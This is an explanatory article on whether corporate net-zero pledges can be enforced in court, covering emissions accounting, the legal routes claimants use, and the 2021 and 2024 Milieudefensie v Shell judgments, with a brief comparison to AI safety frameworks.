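# Enforcing corporate climate targets and net-zero pledges in court, and whether AI safety frameworks could be enforced the same way

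## Corporate climate pledges and the legal routes for enforcing them

A corporate climate pledge is a company's public statement that it will cut its greenhouse gas emissions, usually by a stated percentage by a stated year. The best-known kind is a pledge to reach net zero, where removals of greenhouse gases from the air balance any remaining emissions. About 64 percent of the world's largest companies, with around $40 trillion in annual revenue, now have a net-zero target, according to Sustainability Online's *64% of the world's largest companies have net-zero targets* (2026). Most of these targets are voluntary, so the company chooses the amount, the date and the detailed terms, and can change them later.

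Campaigners, regulators and investors have asked courts to hold companies to these targets, or to stricter ones. The most famous case is Milieudefensie v Shell, in which Dutch environmental groups sought an order that Shell cut its emissions by 45 percent by 2030. They won in 2021 and lost on appeal in 2024. Artificial intelligence developers publish similar documents, called AI safety frameworks, in which they state which dangerous capabilities they will test for and what they will do if they find them. These frameworks also began as promises that companies wrote for themselves, and they raise the same question of whether anyone can enforce them.

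### What a pledge contains

Nearly every net-zero pledge has an end date, usually 2050 or earlier, and most have an interim target. *Net Zero Stocktake 2025* (Straub, Smit and colleagues, 2025) assessed the targets of 1,245 listed companies against eight criteria: formal adoption, an end date no later than 2050, an interim target, a published plan for reaching both the final and interim targets, yearly progress reports, clear rules on carbon credits, coverage of all greenhouse gases, and coverage of the whole value chain. Ninety companies, or 7 percent, met all eight. Another 385, almost a third, had a target but no concrete plan for reaching it.

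The value chain matters because companies usually count their emissions under the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a global accounting standard that sorts emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 covers emissions from operations the company owns or controls. Scope 2 covers emissions from generating the electricity, steam, heating and cooling it buys. Scope 3 covers all other emissions in the value chain, from suppliers' factories to customers' exhaust pipes. According to GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Frequently Asked Questions*, a company has control over its direct emissions but only influence over its indirect ones. Lawyers have since argued a great deal over that difference.

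Nearly all of an oil company's emissions are scope 3. In Shell's appeal, the Hague Court of Appeal (2024) recorded the company's 2023 emissions as 50 million tonnes in scope 1, 7 million in scope 2 and 1,147 million in scope 3. Most of the scope 3 emissions came from customers burning fuel that Shell had sold them. A pledge limited to scopes 1 and 2 would leave out about 95 percent of the total.

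Targets can also be absolute or intensity-based. An absolute target is a cut in total tonnes, while an intensity target is a cut in tonnes per unit of something, such as a barrel of product or a kilowatt-hour sold. Suppose a power company sells 100 million megawatt-hours a year and emits half a tonne of CO2 for each, or 50 million tonnes in total. Ten years later, it has built wind farms alongside its gas plants and emits 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour, but it sells 150 million megawatt-hours. Its total emissions have risen to 60 million tonnes even though its emissions intensity has fallen by 20%.

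| | Start | Ten years later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity sold (million MWh) | 100 | 150 | +50% |
| Intensity (tonnes of CO2 per MWh) | 0.5 | 0.4 | −20% |
| Total emissions (million tonnes) | 50 | 60 | +20% |

The company has met a 20 percent intensity target, but its emissions have risen by a fifth. With that cut in intensity, total emissions fall only if sales grow by less than 25 percent. The World Business Council for Sustainable Development (WBCSD) gives the same warning in the GHG Protocol's corporate standard, which it helped to write, and advises companies with intensity targets to report their absolute emissions as well. A 100 percent cut in net intensity by 2050 would bring the total to net zero however much the company sells, so the two kinds of target can conflict only in the decades before then.

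Shell's 2021 strategy combined all of this. The company aimed for net zero by 2050. It set an absolute target of cutting emissions 50 percent from 2016 levels by 2030, but only for scopes 1 and 2. For the energy products it sold, it set intensity targets, with cuts of 20 percent by 2030, 45 percent by 2035 and 100 percent by 2050. It would pursue these "in step with society". A 2018 Shell report had stated that condition more fully, saying the company aimed for cuts "assuming society aligns itself with the Paris Agreement's goals". Shell can therefore move slowly without breaking its pledge if society does too. The Hague Court of Appeal noted that in 2024 Shell lowered the 2030 intensity target to a range of 15 to 20 percent and dropped the 2035 one, citing uncertainty about the pace of the energy transition. Shell also added an ambition to cut customers' emissions from its oil products,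 but not its gas, by 15 to 20 percent by 2030.

A company that offsets its emissions pays someone else to cut or remove emissions and subtracts the result from its own total. It does this by buying carbon credits, each of which should represent one tonne cut or removed. Straub and colleagues note that the project might have gone ahead without the money, and that sellers often exaggerate how many tonnes it cut or removed. They cite an investigation which found that 90 percent of the rainforest credits traded on Verra, a large credit platform, did not represent real reductions. Almost a third of the companies in their database still allow credits to count towards net zero, and 60 percent of those set no conditions, such as a maximum share.

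Even the emissions that a company reports as its own are uncertain. Accounting choices alone can make a company's reported emissions vary by roughly a factor of two, according to IIASA's *The trillion-dollar question behind corporate net-zero pledges* (2026), a research summary from a systems analysis institute near Vienna. The accounting rules are also being revised, and GHG Protocol (2026) expects the new version in late 2028. This is a legal problem as well as a technical one, because a judge who orders a company to cut its emissions by a given percentage has to be able to tell whether it has done so.

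### Where the 45 percent comes from

The benchmark in most of these disputes is the 2015 Paris Agreement, in which states agreed to keep global warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to aim for no more than 1.5°C. The agreement requires states to draw up national plans, each more ambitious than the last, but it sets no target for any company.

In 2018 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, published *Global Warming of 1.5 ºC*, a report on what meeting the 1.5°C goal would take. Its summary for policymakers (Allen, Babiker and colleagues) uses modelled pathways, or computer scenarios of how the world's energy use, land use and emissions might develop. In the pathways that keep warming within 1.5°C, or exceed it by less than 0.1°C, global net CO2 emissions fall by about 45 percent from 2010 levels by 2030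 and reach net zero around 2050. The 2030 cut is between 40 and 60 percent in the middle half of those pathways. For a 2°C limit, the cut by 2030 is about 25 percent.

The 45 percent is a global average, and emissions from different parts of the economy fall at different rates. In 1.5°C scenarios, the use of coal without carbon capture falls by 67 to 82 percent by 2030, while oil and gas decline more slowly. The 45 percent is also a net figure, and all the pathways rely on removing CO2 from the air, between 100 and 1,000 billion tonnes over the century. It also comes from models, and in its caption to four illustrative pathways the IPCC warns that they "do not indicate requirements". None of this makes the figure wrong as a description of what 1.5°C requires of the world as a whole. But requiring a particular company to cut its emissions by 45 percent takes a further argument about who should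 do how much, which climate science does not supply.

The IPCC's 45 percent cut is measured from 2010, whereas the Shell claimants asked for 45 percent from 2019. Global emissions rose between those years, so the same percentage cut from 2019 leaves more CO2 in the air. A later IPCC report put the global cut needed from 2019 at 48 percent.

The world is far from any of these pathways. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) projects 2.7°C of warming by 2100 under current policies, and 1.9°C if governments carry out everything they have announced.

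### Why a pledge binds nobody by itself

Nobody can normally use contract law to hold a company to a public pledge to reach net zero by 2050. A contract requires one side to make an offer, intending it as a legal commitment, and the other to accept it. English law also requires something in exchange. Companies make net-zero pledges to everyone without asking for anything in return, and they tend to word them as an "ambition" or an "aim".

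A public announcement can become a contract, but announcing a climate target isn't enough. In Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball Company, an English case of 1893, a manufacturer had promised £100 to anyone who caught influenza after using its product as directed, and had deposited £1,000 in a bank to show that it was serious. Mrs Carlill used the product, fell ill and won the £100. The promise specified the sum, when it was payable and what the customer had to do. A person who reads a sustainability report does nothing in return for the company's pledge, and suffers no loss of her own if the company misses its target. A company can write its target into a real contract, such as a loan whose interest rate depends on its emissions, but then only the lender can enforce it, on the loan's terms, and not the public.

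Having a climate target validated doesn't give outsiders a right to sue the company either, though it does give them a better yardstick. The Science Based Targets initiative, which checks corporate targets against climate science, passed 10,000 companies with validated targets in January 2026 (SBTi, 2026).

Companies often revise their targets. *Corporate climate targets often change before their deadlines* (Salvador, 2026) reports on a working paper by Joseph Aldy, Michael Toffel, Alison Ong and Lavender Yang, who assembled a database of corporate targets from public documents covering 2000 to 2024. Of the companies that had announced an emissions target, 83 percent revised it before the target year. A revision can tighten or loosen a target (Shell's revisions did both within four years), so this figure is not the share of companies that broke their promises. It is still discouraging for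 a would-be claimant, because the target may no longer exist by the time it falls due.

### Four routes to a court

Anyone who wants to enforce a climate target therefore needs some other legal rule that attaches consequences to what the company does or says. Claimants have used four such rules, and the details vary by country.

| Route | Who can sue | What the claimant must prove | What a court can order |
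|---|---|---|---|
| Duty of care | People whom the harm threatens; in the Netherlands, also organisations acting for them | That the care society expects includes a cut in emissions, how large a cut, and that the company is about to fall short | A reduction order: lower emissions by a stated amount by a stated date |
| Statutory plan | Whoever the statute allows: in France, anyone with a sufficient legal interest; elsewhere often only a regulator | That the statute covers the company, and that its plan is missing or inadequate | Publish, complete or carry out the plan, often with a penalty for each day of delay |
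| Misleading advertising | Consumer groups, competitors or regulators | That a statement is likely to deceive an average consumer and affect a purchase | Stop making the claim or correct it; in some countries, pay a fine |
| Promises to investors | Investors in the company's securities; financial regulators | That a statement was false or misleading and mattered to investors; for compensation, usually a resulting loss as well | Compensation, penalties or corrected disclosures |

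The duty of care is an obligation under tort law, the law of civil wrongs, to act with the care that society expects. In the Netherlands it rests on an unwritten standard under Article 6:162 of the Civil Code. Judges fill in this standard from legislation, fundamental rights, earlier cases and expert reports. A company can owe the duty without having made a climate pledge, and claimants can ask for an order before it has missed any deadline if they show that a breach is coming. Dutch law also lets an association sue on behalf of a group whose interests are similar enough to bundle. In the Shell case the courts accepted the residents of the Netherlands as such a group but rejected a claim on behalf of the world's population. The Hague Court of Appeal also gave a practical reason for allowing collective claims, saying it could hardly imagine all those residents suing Shell one by one.

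A claim is less uncertain when a statute sets out the company's duty. Since 2017, French law has required large companies to publish and carry out a vigilance plan to prevent serious harm to people and the environment, so a claimant there does not have to persuade a judge that an unwritten duty exists. But because the duty concerns a plan, a company that loses such a case can produce a better plan and go on emitting much as before, unless the statute also specifies what the plan must achieve.

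The company's own pledge is central to the case only in the other two routes, which treat it as a statement that may be false. The law on misleading commercial practices covers what a company tells its customers, including misleading environmental claims, commonly called greenwashing. The law on promises to investors covers what it tells the people who buy its shares and bonds. Both routes are limited as ways of enforcing a target. An advertiser can usually comply by deleting the claim, without meeting the target. A company that sincerely meant its target when it announced it but later gave up on it has generally not misled its investors by failing, although it may mislead them if it does not tell them it has given up.

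All four differ from claims for damages for past climate harm. A coastal town suing an oil company for part of the cost of flood damage, for example, must prove its loss, link that loss to climate change, and link some share of climate change to the company's emissions over many decades. It doesn't matter whether the company ever had a target, and meeting one now would not remove liability for past emissions. *Milieudefensie v Shell* (Dolmans and Wildner, 2024), a commentary by two lawyers at the firm Cleary Gottlieb, suggests that courts could divide liability in such cases according to each company's contribution, which would avoid the difficulty of choosing a percentage for future emissions cuts. Investors can also win damages, but for losses on their securities.

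The Shell case sought an emissions cut based on climate science and the Civil Code, although it is often described as an attempt to make Shell keep its climate promises. When Milieudefensie, the Dutch branch of Friends of the Earth, sued in 2019, Shell's stated ambition was to cut the net carbon intensity of its products by about 20 percent by 2035. By the appeal, the claim was for an absolute cut of 45 percent across all three scopes by the end of 2030, with 35 and 25 percent as fallbacks, so Shell could have kept its own pledge and still lost. The claimants took the percentage from climate science and the duty to meet it from the Civil Code. Shell's pledges were used as evidence of what the company was likely to do. The district court found them too vague and conditional to rule out a breach, while the appeal court, as Dolmans and Wildner explain, counted Shell's public commitments and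 its progress in its favour on scopes 1 and 2.

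## The 2021 order that Shell cut emissions by 45 percent

The Hague District Court (2021) ordered Royal Dutch Shell, then the parent company of the Shell group, to cut the group's CO2 emissions by a net 45 percent from 2019 levels by the end of 2030. The judgment came on 26 May, two years after Milieudefensie and its fellow claimants sued. According to Macchi and van Zeben's *Business and human rights implications of climate change litigation*, this was the first time a court had required a private company to make a specific cut beyond what government rules already demanded.

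### Who could sue, and under which law

Seven organisations and 17,379 individuals brought the claim. The court refused to let the organisations represent the world's population, because climate change will affect people around the world at very different times and in very different ways, so their interests are too different to combine in one action. It let them represent current and future residents of the Netherlands and the inhabitants of the Wadden Sea area, a tidal coast that continues into Germany. Climate change will affect these people unequally too, but the differences are much smaller.

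This ruling removed ActionAid from the case, because it works mainly in developing countries and does little for Dutch residents. The 17,379 individual claimants also had to drop out. Dutch law lets individuals sue alongside a collective action only if they have a concrete interest of their own, and these claimants wanted the same thing the organisations were already seeking for everyone.

The court weighed the burden on a global company only against harm in one small part of the world. Mayer (2022), in *The duty of care of fossil-fuel producers for climate change mitigation*, argues that the case for a worldwide cut would have been much stronger if the court had counted its worldwide benefits.

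The parties also disputed which country's law applied. An EU regulation known as Rome II lets people who claim for environmental damage choose the law of the country where "the event giving rise to the damage" took place. Shell argued that the events were the emissions, which come from refineries, cars and power stations all over the world, so the claim would fall under many legal systems. It said group policy was only a preparatory step, because adopting a policy doesn't damage anything. The court found this too narrow. It reasoned that climate damage has many causes, so there can be more than one such event, and that the policy Shell set for the group from The Hague was an independent cause, so Dutch law applied. The court added that Rome II's ordinary rule would have led to Dutch law anyway for the residents of the Netherlands.

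Mayer points out that if one kind of damage can arise from several such events in different countries, claimants can choose whichever country's law suits them best. Multinationals therefore face a greater risk of such claims, at least in Europe.

### How the court filled in the duty of care

The court considered fourteen factors to decide what the unwritten standard in Article 6:162 required of Shell. Macchi and van Zeben sort these factors into five groups.

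| Group | Factors |
|---|---|
| Shell's position | Its role in setting group policy; its control and influence over the emissions of the group and its business relations |
| Emissions and their effects | The size of the group's emissions; the consequences for the Netherlands and the Wadden area |
| Rules and standards | The rights to life and to private and family life; the UN Guiding Principles; emissions trading, permits and existing commitments |
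| Climate science | What it takes to prevent dangerous climate change; the possible pathways for cutting emissions |
| Effectiveness and fairness | The need to cut emissions while meeting growing energy demand; whether an obligation would work; the responsibility of states and society; the burden on Shell; proportionality |

The court could treat Shell's more than 1,100 companies as one because the parent company controlled group policy. The parent emitted little itself, and its subsidiaries ran the operations. But it drew up their general policy and investment guidelines, and the court held that this made it as responsible for their emissions as for its own activities. Shell was also linked to its customers' emissions because it decides what mix of energy the group sells, and it did not dispute that this mix influences what they emit. Long-term contracts and drilling concessions limited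 its choices, but it could still decline to invest in new oil and gas.

Shell's emissions were larger than those of many states, including the Netherlands, and nobody disputed that they contributed to climate change there. The country had warmed by about 1.7 degrees, roughly twice the global average. The court listed the expected consequences, including deaths in heatwaves, more infectious disease, flooding and drought. Shell objected that the claimants had paid too little attention to adaptation, such as air conditioning and coastal defences. The court accepted that these measures could reduce the risks but found that very serious ones would remain.

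The court then used human rights to help decide what care society expects. Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the right to life, and Article 8 protects the right to private and family life. The Supreme Court had already held in Urgenda, the case in which Dutch courts ordered the state to cut national emissions, that both articles protect people against dangerous climate change. The Convention binds states, so the claimants could not invoke it directly against a company. The court instead applied it indirectly, which lawyers call indirect horizontal effect. It reasoned that these rights embody values for society as a whole and so help to show the standard of care.

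The court used the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights to get from the duties of states to those of companies. Under these principles, companies should avoid infringing human rights and address any harm in which they are involved. The principles are soft law, which carries authority but isn't binding. The court nevertheless treated them as a global standard of expected conduct that applies whether or not governments meet their own obligations. They cover a company's entire value chain, which for Shell includes the customers who burn its fuel. A company should do more under them when it is large and the harm is severe.

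Shell's website stated its support for the Guiding Principles, but the court held that it was irrelevant whether Shell had committed to them. Legal Planet's *Another Historic Climate Court Ruling in the Netherlands*, a critical commentary, warned that such rulings would make companies less willing to commit to human rights and emissions cuts. On this point the judgment gives companies little reason to avoid commitments, since the court would have held Shell to the same standard if Shell had never stated its support.

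A more serious objection to the use of soft law is that states chose not to make these norms binding, yet a national court gave them binding effect through an open clause in its civil code. André Nollkaemper's *Shell's Responsibility for Climate Change* (Verfassungsblog, 2021) calls this "uneasy", but notes that the norms were only a few factors among many. It also asks whether it wouldn't be odd to say that a company acts with due care when its emissions interfere with human rights and make it harder for states to reach their climate targets.

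### From a global average to a company figure

Neither the Convention nor the Guiding Principles contains a percentage, so the court relied on the Paris Agreement and the IPCC's 2018 report to set one. It reasoned that the report's pathways that cut emissions by 45 percent offered the best chance of avoiding the worst consequences of climate change, with a 50 percent chance of keeping warming to 1.5°C and an 85 percent chance of keeping it to 2°C.

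Shell argued in its written defence, the *Conclusie van antwoord* (2019), that there was no prescribed route to the Paris goals and that reaching net zero did not require eliminating fossil fuels. The court largely agreed, accepting that the IPCC prescribes no pathway, that no single pathway is right for everyone, and that the IPCC does not address how to divide the effort between sectors, let alone companies. But it also found a widely endorsed consensus that the world should follow the 45 percent pathways, and noted that the EU and the Dutch state were pursuing similar ones.

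To decide Shell's share, the court relied on a 2020 University of Oxford survey of guidelines for net-zero targets. The survey found broad agreement that every company should work towards net zero by 2050 independently of others, and that those with more capacity should move faster. It also found that few guidelines turned this principle into different targets for different actors, and that how to do so "remains an open question".

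The court acknowledged that no settled method existed but held that the consensus gave it "sufficient starting points". It reasoned that much could be expected of a company with Shell's size and influence, and that Shell should therefore take a 45 percent cut as its guideline.

The choice of 45 percent is the weakest step in the judgment. The Oxford survey is good evidence that Shell had to act, and it even suggests that a large company should do more than average, but it does not suggest any particular number. The court in effect used the global average because it had no other figure, and did not explain why an oil and gas company's emissions should fall at the same rate as the world's.

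The court also accepted the claimants' base year of 2019 in place of the IPCC's 2010. Shell's emissions were higher in 2019, so the later base year made the target easier for the company to meet. The court considered it close enough to the scientific consensus.

### What Shell had to do

The order required Shell to cut the group's total yearly CO2 emissions, or cause them to be cut, by at least a net 45 percent from their 2019 level by the end of 2030. It covered all three scopes of emissions, from both the group's operations and the energy products it sold.

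In its reasoning, the court divided this into two duties. Shell had an obligation of result for the group's own activities, so it had to achieve the cut. It had a "significant best-efforts obligation" for its suppliers and customers, which required it to take the necessary steps and use its influence, but not to guarantee the outcome.

Most of Shell's emissions fell under the second duty, because 85 percent of the emissions it reported for 2018 were scope 3. Eliminating the rest would have cut the total by only 15 percent, so Shell could not get near 45 percent without a large fall in its customers' emissions or extensive offsetting. The order sets a single figure for all emissions, and the distinction between the two duties appears only in the court's reasoning. If Shell had made serious efforts and still missed the target, a later judge would have had to work out from that reasoning whether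 it had complied.

The court wrote that best efforts might require Shell to give up new investments in extracting fossil fuels or to limit its production. But Shell could choose how to reduce emissions, and could cut more in one business or country and less in another. It also had more flexibility because the target was for net emissions. The court rejected the claimants' argument for a pathway without any compensation for emissions because that pathway went beyond the scientific consensus, which allows for removing CO2 from the air.

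The court based the order on an imminent breach, not on a finding that Shell's current emissions were unlawful. It inferred the breach from Shell's own plans, which contained no emissions target for 2030. (The court considered developments only up to 13 January 2021, so the targets in Shell's 2021 strategy came too late.) In a cautionary note in a 2020 briefing, Shell had told investors that its "operating plans and budgets do not reflect Shell's net-zero emissions ambition". Companies write such notes to protect themselves against investors who might later say they were misled, but this one helped the claimants. The claimants also argued that Shell's planned exploration for new oil and gas was incompatible with the cut, and Shell did not sufficiently contest this.

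Shell had to start complying at once. The court made the order provisionally enforceable, so an appeal would not suspend it, although the court recognised that the consequences might be hard to undo. It set no penalty for missing the target. Shell said in a statement that day that it had already stepped up its efforts to reach net zero by 2050 in step with society, a condition that the court had just held to be incompatible with Shell's individual responsibility.

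### How the court answered Shell's defences

Shell argued that the energy transition was a matter for legislators and politicians. The court replied that deciding whether a company has a legal obligation is the job of the courts. Dutch judges can also reject a claim, but they have little choice about deciding a case that is properly before them. Burgers (2022) notes in *An Apology Leading to Dystopia* that they can face prosecution if they refuse to give a decision.

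Shell had more success with its argument about emissions trading. Under the EU's scheme, companies in energy-intensive industries must surrender an allowance for each tonne they emit, and the authorities limit the number of allowances. Shell argued that the scheme protected it from further obligations. The court agreed, but only for the emissions that the scheme covered and only up to the scheme's target, which was then a 43 percent cut between 2005 and 2030. If that target required less than the court's order, Shell had to make up the difference. Most of its emissions fell outside the scheme. Its permits and drilling concessions gave it no protection, because nothing showed that the authorities had considered CO2 when granting them.

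Shell also argued that competitors would supply whatever it stopped selling. The court held that this would not excuse Shell from doing its part even if it were true, and doubted that it was. It cited research finding that each barrel of oil left undeveloped in one region leads to 0.2 to 0.6 fewer barrels consumed worldwide. On those figures, other producers would replace 40 to 80 percent of the missing oil, so a cut by Shell would reduce global consumption, but by much less than the cut itself. The appeal court gave the argument more weight.

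Shell also pointed to the world's growing need for affordable energy. The court answered that the world had to meet this need within its climate targets. The judges had asked Shell to specify the burden on it, but it had not done so. They accepted that the consequences would be far-reaching and could limit the group's growth, but held that the threat to human rights outweighed Shell's commercial interests.

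### Was 45 percent justified?

Mayer accepts that Shell had a duty to cut its emissions but criticizes the 45 percent figure. He cites an International Energy Agency projection, based on similar assumptions to the court's pathway, in which CO2 emissions from coal fall by 57 percent between 2010 and 2030, from oil by 30 percent and from gas by 1 percent. Emissions from oil and gas together fall by 19 percent. Shell sells oil and gas but not coal, so the court ordered it to make a much deeper cut than the projection shows for its industry.

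He also asks why the court chose a pathway with a 45 percent cut when another IPCC pathway, with a cut of only 25 percent, gives a 66 percent chance of staying below 2°C. Burgers answers this well by pointing out that the Paris Agreement aims for "well below" 2°C, and that few people would board an aeroplane if a third of all flights crashed.

Her defence of applying the 45 percent figure to Shell is less convincing. She agrees that emissions will fall at different rates in different sectors, but argues that the figure resulted from the rules of evidence. A Dutch civil judge must treat a fact as established if one side asserts it and the other does not sufficiently dispute it. The claimants asserted that Shell's duty was 45 percent, and in her view Shell failed to show why it should do less. Procedure also explains the base year, since a court cannot award more than the claimants ask for.

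Mayer (2022) replies in *Judicial Interpretation of Tort Law in Milieudefensie v. Shell* that the court could have recognised a duty and still found that the claimants had not proved their figure. The text of the judgment supports him. Shell did dispute applying the global figure to a single company, and the court agreed that the IPCC had not done this. The passage that Burgers cites for Shell's failure to dispute the figure is about whether Shell's policies and investment plans were compatible with the target, not how the court arrived at it. Campaigners may also not welcome a consequence of her account. If the 45 percent figure resulted from what these two sides argued, it was not a rule for oil companies in general, and a better-prepared defendant could expect a different number.

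Mayer thinks the court should have considered what other oil and gas companies were doing as well as what the climate requires. Burgers objects that this would let an industry set its own standard of care. She gives the example of asbestos, which most construction companies were still using when it was making their workers ill. Mayer replies that in a 1990 asbestos case the Dutch Supreme Court did consider which safety measures were customary in similar companies. He proposes only that a court take industry practice into account, not that the practice settle the matter. But he concedes that this would not produce a very ambitious or clear-cut standard, so deriving a percentage would have been no easier.

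Legal Planet predicted in 2021 that a higher court would confine the order to Shell's direct emissions and those of its suppliers and customers in the Netherlands. In November 2024, the appeal court went further and rejected the 45 percent requirement, though it upheld the duty of care (Giabardo, 2024, *Expert highlights corporate climate responsibility and limits of litigation*).

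## The 2024 appeal: a duty to cut emissions without a number

On 12 November 2024 the Hague Court of Appeal quashed the 45 percent order, which had been in force for three and a half years, and dismissed all of Milieudefensie's claims. But it held that Shell has its own legal duty to limit its CO2 emissions, and that obeying climate legislation is not enough to meet it. The court found no percentage it could attach to that duty. Milieudefensie then appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, which heard both sides on 22 May 2026, according to AFP's *Shell clashes with climate activists in Dutch Supreme Court* (2026). Chambers' *Climate Change Regulation 2026* (2026) forecasts a judgment in the second or third quarter of 2027.

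The foundation Milieu en Mens (Environment and People) joined the appeal on Shell's side and argued that a forced cut in emissions would threaten affordable and secure energy. Shell no longer disputed that Dutch law applied. Milieudefensie asked the court to tighten the 2021 order, including by clarifying that Shell could not comply by selling assets and had to minimize its use of offsets. The court refused to consider these requests because Milieudefensie had not filed its own appeal, and Shell's appeal could not leave Shell worse off. Not having appealed also weakened Milieudefensie's position later in the judgment, when the court considered what a reduction order would achieve.

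### The duty that survived

Like the district court, the Court of Appeal started from human rights, but by 2024 it had more to draw on. That April, the European Court of Human Rights had ruled in Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz v Switzerland that Article 8 of the Convention entitles people to effective state protection from the serious effects of climate change. Courts in Pakistan, Colombia, Brazil, India and the US state of Montana had also linked climate change to fundamental rights, and in 2022 the UN General Assembly had recognised a right to a clean, healthy and sustainable environment. In paragraph 7.17, the Court of Appeal concluded that people undoubtedly have a human right to protection from dangerous climate change.

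The court again applied this right to Shell indirectly, through the unwritten standard of care. It said that what the standard requires of a company depends partly on how serious the danger is, how much the company has contributed to it, and how much the company can do about it. Shell had been a major seller of fossil fuels for over a hundred years and still was, so the court expected more of it than of most companies.

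Dutch courts usually apply a different test to dangerous situations, which comes from a 1965 Supreme Court case about an open cellar hatch. They weigh factors such as the chance of an accident against the trouble of taking precautions. The Court of Appeal did not use this test because worldwide climate change is not quite the kind of danger judges developed it for.

The three factors also address critics' complaint that the 2021 judgment had not explained how Shell differed from any other company that emits CO2. The Dutch law firm Stibbe points out in *No reduction order for Shell on appeal* that other companies can now argue that they don't have a similar responsibility. A supermarket chain, for example, emits CO2 but has not spent a century selling the fuels that cause most of climate change.

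Shell's main objection was that cutting emissions is a matter for legislators, who can weigh climate protection against the cost and security of energy. This argument had become stronger since 2021 because the EU had adopted a large package of climate laws. It had raised the 2030 target of its emissions trading scheme from a 43 percent cut to 62 percent. It had also created a second scheme that will make fuel suppliers buy allowances for the fuel burned in road transport and buildings, where Shell said about three quarters of its scope 3 emissions arise. Large companies also had to report their emissions, and a new due diligence directive would require them to adopt climate transition plans. None of these laws required any company to cut its emissions by a set percentage.

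Shell took this to mean that legislators had deliberately left such percentages out, so a court should not add one. The Court of Appeal disagreed, holding that neither the EU nor the Dutch legislator had declared its climate rules exhaustive, and that governments had stressed that companies have a duty of their own. Shell also argued that civil judges should show the same restraint as the European Court of Human Rights, which leaves states a wide choice of climate measures. The Court of Appeal replied that a company can have a definite legal obligation and still choose how to meet it.

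Existing legislation nevertheless affects what the duty requires. A judge applying the standard of care must consider, for example, what the company already has to do under the trading schemes. The court also remarked that emissions trading does not fit well with an order against one company. Companies can trade their allowances, so one can emit more if another emits less, whereas a reduction order requires a particular company to cut emissions.

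*Corporate Climate Responsibility After “Milieudefensie vs. Shell” Court of Appeal Decision*, a post on EJIL: Talk!, emphasizes that the appeal judges kept the reasoning behind the 2021 judgment and that a company cannot defend itself merely by showing that it complied with legislation. It is harder to say what the company must do beyond complying with legislation.

### Why the court found no percentage

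Since no law set a figure for Shell, the court considered whether climate science provided one. Like the district court, it accepted that there was a broad consensus that net global emissions must fall by 45 percent by 2030 to limit warming to 1.5°C. Milieudefensie argued that this figure should apply to Shell because there was no agreed way to divide the cut among companies. It said that the world will reach the target if every company cuts by 45 percent, but if some do less, nobody can be sure that others will do more. It added that energy accounts for four fifths of global CO2 emissions, so energy companies could hardly cut less than the average.

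Voluntary standards also supported it. The Science Based Targets initiative had called it best practice for companies to cut their scope 3 emissions at least as fast as global emissions must fall. Race to Zero, a UN-backed campaign, asked its members for an interim target that reflected a fair share of a 50 percent global cut by 2030. A UN expert group recommended that companies able to cut by more than 50 percent do so.

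The court answered that 45 percent is an average over every sector, country and fuel. Some will have to cut more and others less, and the figure doesn't show which group a company belongs to. The court could have applied the average to Shell only if it found it plausible that Shell's products and customers were representative of the world's. Shell had argued that they weren't, and Milieudefensie had not contested this. For example, Shell doesn't sell coal, which has to decline fastest.

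The court's example of the problem was a customer that switches from coal to gas. Suppose a power station emits 10 million tonnes of CO2 a year burning another company's coal, then switches to Shell's gas and emits 5 million. Global emissions fall by 5 million tonnes, but Shell's scope 3 emissions rise by 5 million. Under a limit on Shell's total emissions, the sale would count against Shell even though it helped the climate, at least in the short run.

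Maria Antonia Tigre and Marlies Hesselman object to this example in a 2024 commentary for Columbia Law School's climate law blog. New gas infrastructure lasts for decades, and a country that builds it may put off building wind and solar power. The court described this risk elsewhere in its judgment but ignored it here. It also made no finding on how much of Shell's gas replaces coal, rather than replacing renewables or meeting new demand. These are good reasons to doubt that Shell's gas sales help the climate, but they don't show that Shell must cut its emissions by 45 percent. The court needed the example only to show that Shell's emissions and the world's can move in opposite directions.

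The court gave Shell's customer base as another reason not to set a number. It cited International Energy Agency (IEA) projections for a path to net zero, in which emissions between 2022 and 2030 fall by almost half in electricity, around 40 percent in buildings, around 25 percent in transport and 20 percent in industry. About half of Shell's scope 3 emissions come from transport and a quarter from buildings. If the remaining quarter falls at a rate between those for industry and electricity, customers with this mix would cut their emissions by roughly 28 to 35 percent. The court did not do this calculation, which uses a different base year from the claim, but it shows how much the mix matters. The court's reasoning is stronger for transport than for buildings, which it also counted among the slower sectors even though their projected cut of 40 percent is close to the global average.

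Milieudefensie argued that a 45 percent cut would still let Shell sell 55 percent as much fossil fuel as in 2019, and that this would be enough for customers who could not switch quickly. It also relied on equity, the principle that rich countries should cut emissions faster because they caused most of the problem and gained most from it. The court accepted the principle but found it too general to set a number for a company.

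### Could the court have used a figure for oil and gas?

A percentage specific to oil and gas would avoid the problem that the global average includes coal, and the parties gave the court many to choose from. These came from the IEA, the UN Environment Programme, the International Institute for Sustainable Development, which is a research organisation, and the Tyndall Centre, a British climate research centre. The Tyndall Centre calculated separate cuts for rich and poor producing countries. Shell submitted the effects it expected from the EU's package of climate laws.

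| Source | Cut in oil by 2030 | Cut in gas by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| IEA net-zero scenario, 2021 | 35% | 18% |
| IEA net-zero scenario, 2023 update | 28% | 23% |
| UN Environment Programme, 2021, as Milieudefensie calculated it | 36% | 28% |
| International Institute for Sustainable Development, 2022 | 30% (with gas) | 30% (with oil) |
| Tyndall Centre, 2022, richest producing countries | 74% (with gas) | 74% (with oil) |
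| Tyndall Centre, 2022, poorest producing countries | 14% (with gas) | 14% (with oil) |
| EU climate package, according to Shell | 12% | 18% |

Some of these figures are cuts in production and others are cuts in emissions from burning fuel, and their base years vary. Both sides hired experts, who criticised each other's conclusions. Milieudefensie converted the experts' figures to a common base year of 2019 and arrived at cuts of 28.5 to 51.7 percent for oil and 30.1 to 50.5 percent for gas. Shell disputed the conversion. The court held that even on Milieudefensie's numbers, the range was too wide to support an order against a specific company.

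The court considered using the IEA's figures, since neither side had hired the agency. But the IEA had published its scenario as one possible path to net zero, not as a legal standard for a company. It had also changed its figures considerably within two years, lowering the cut for oil and raising the one for gas. The court thought figures that keep changing were incompatible with an order that fixes a percentage until 2030.

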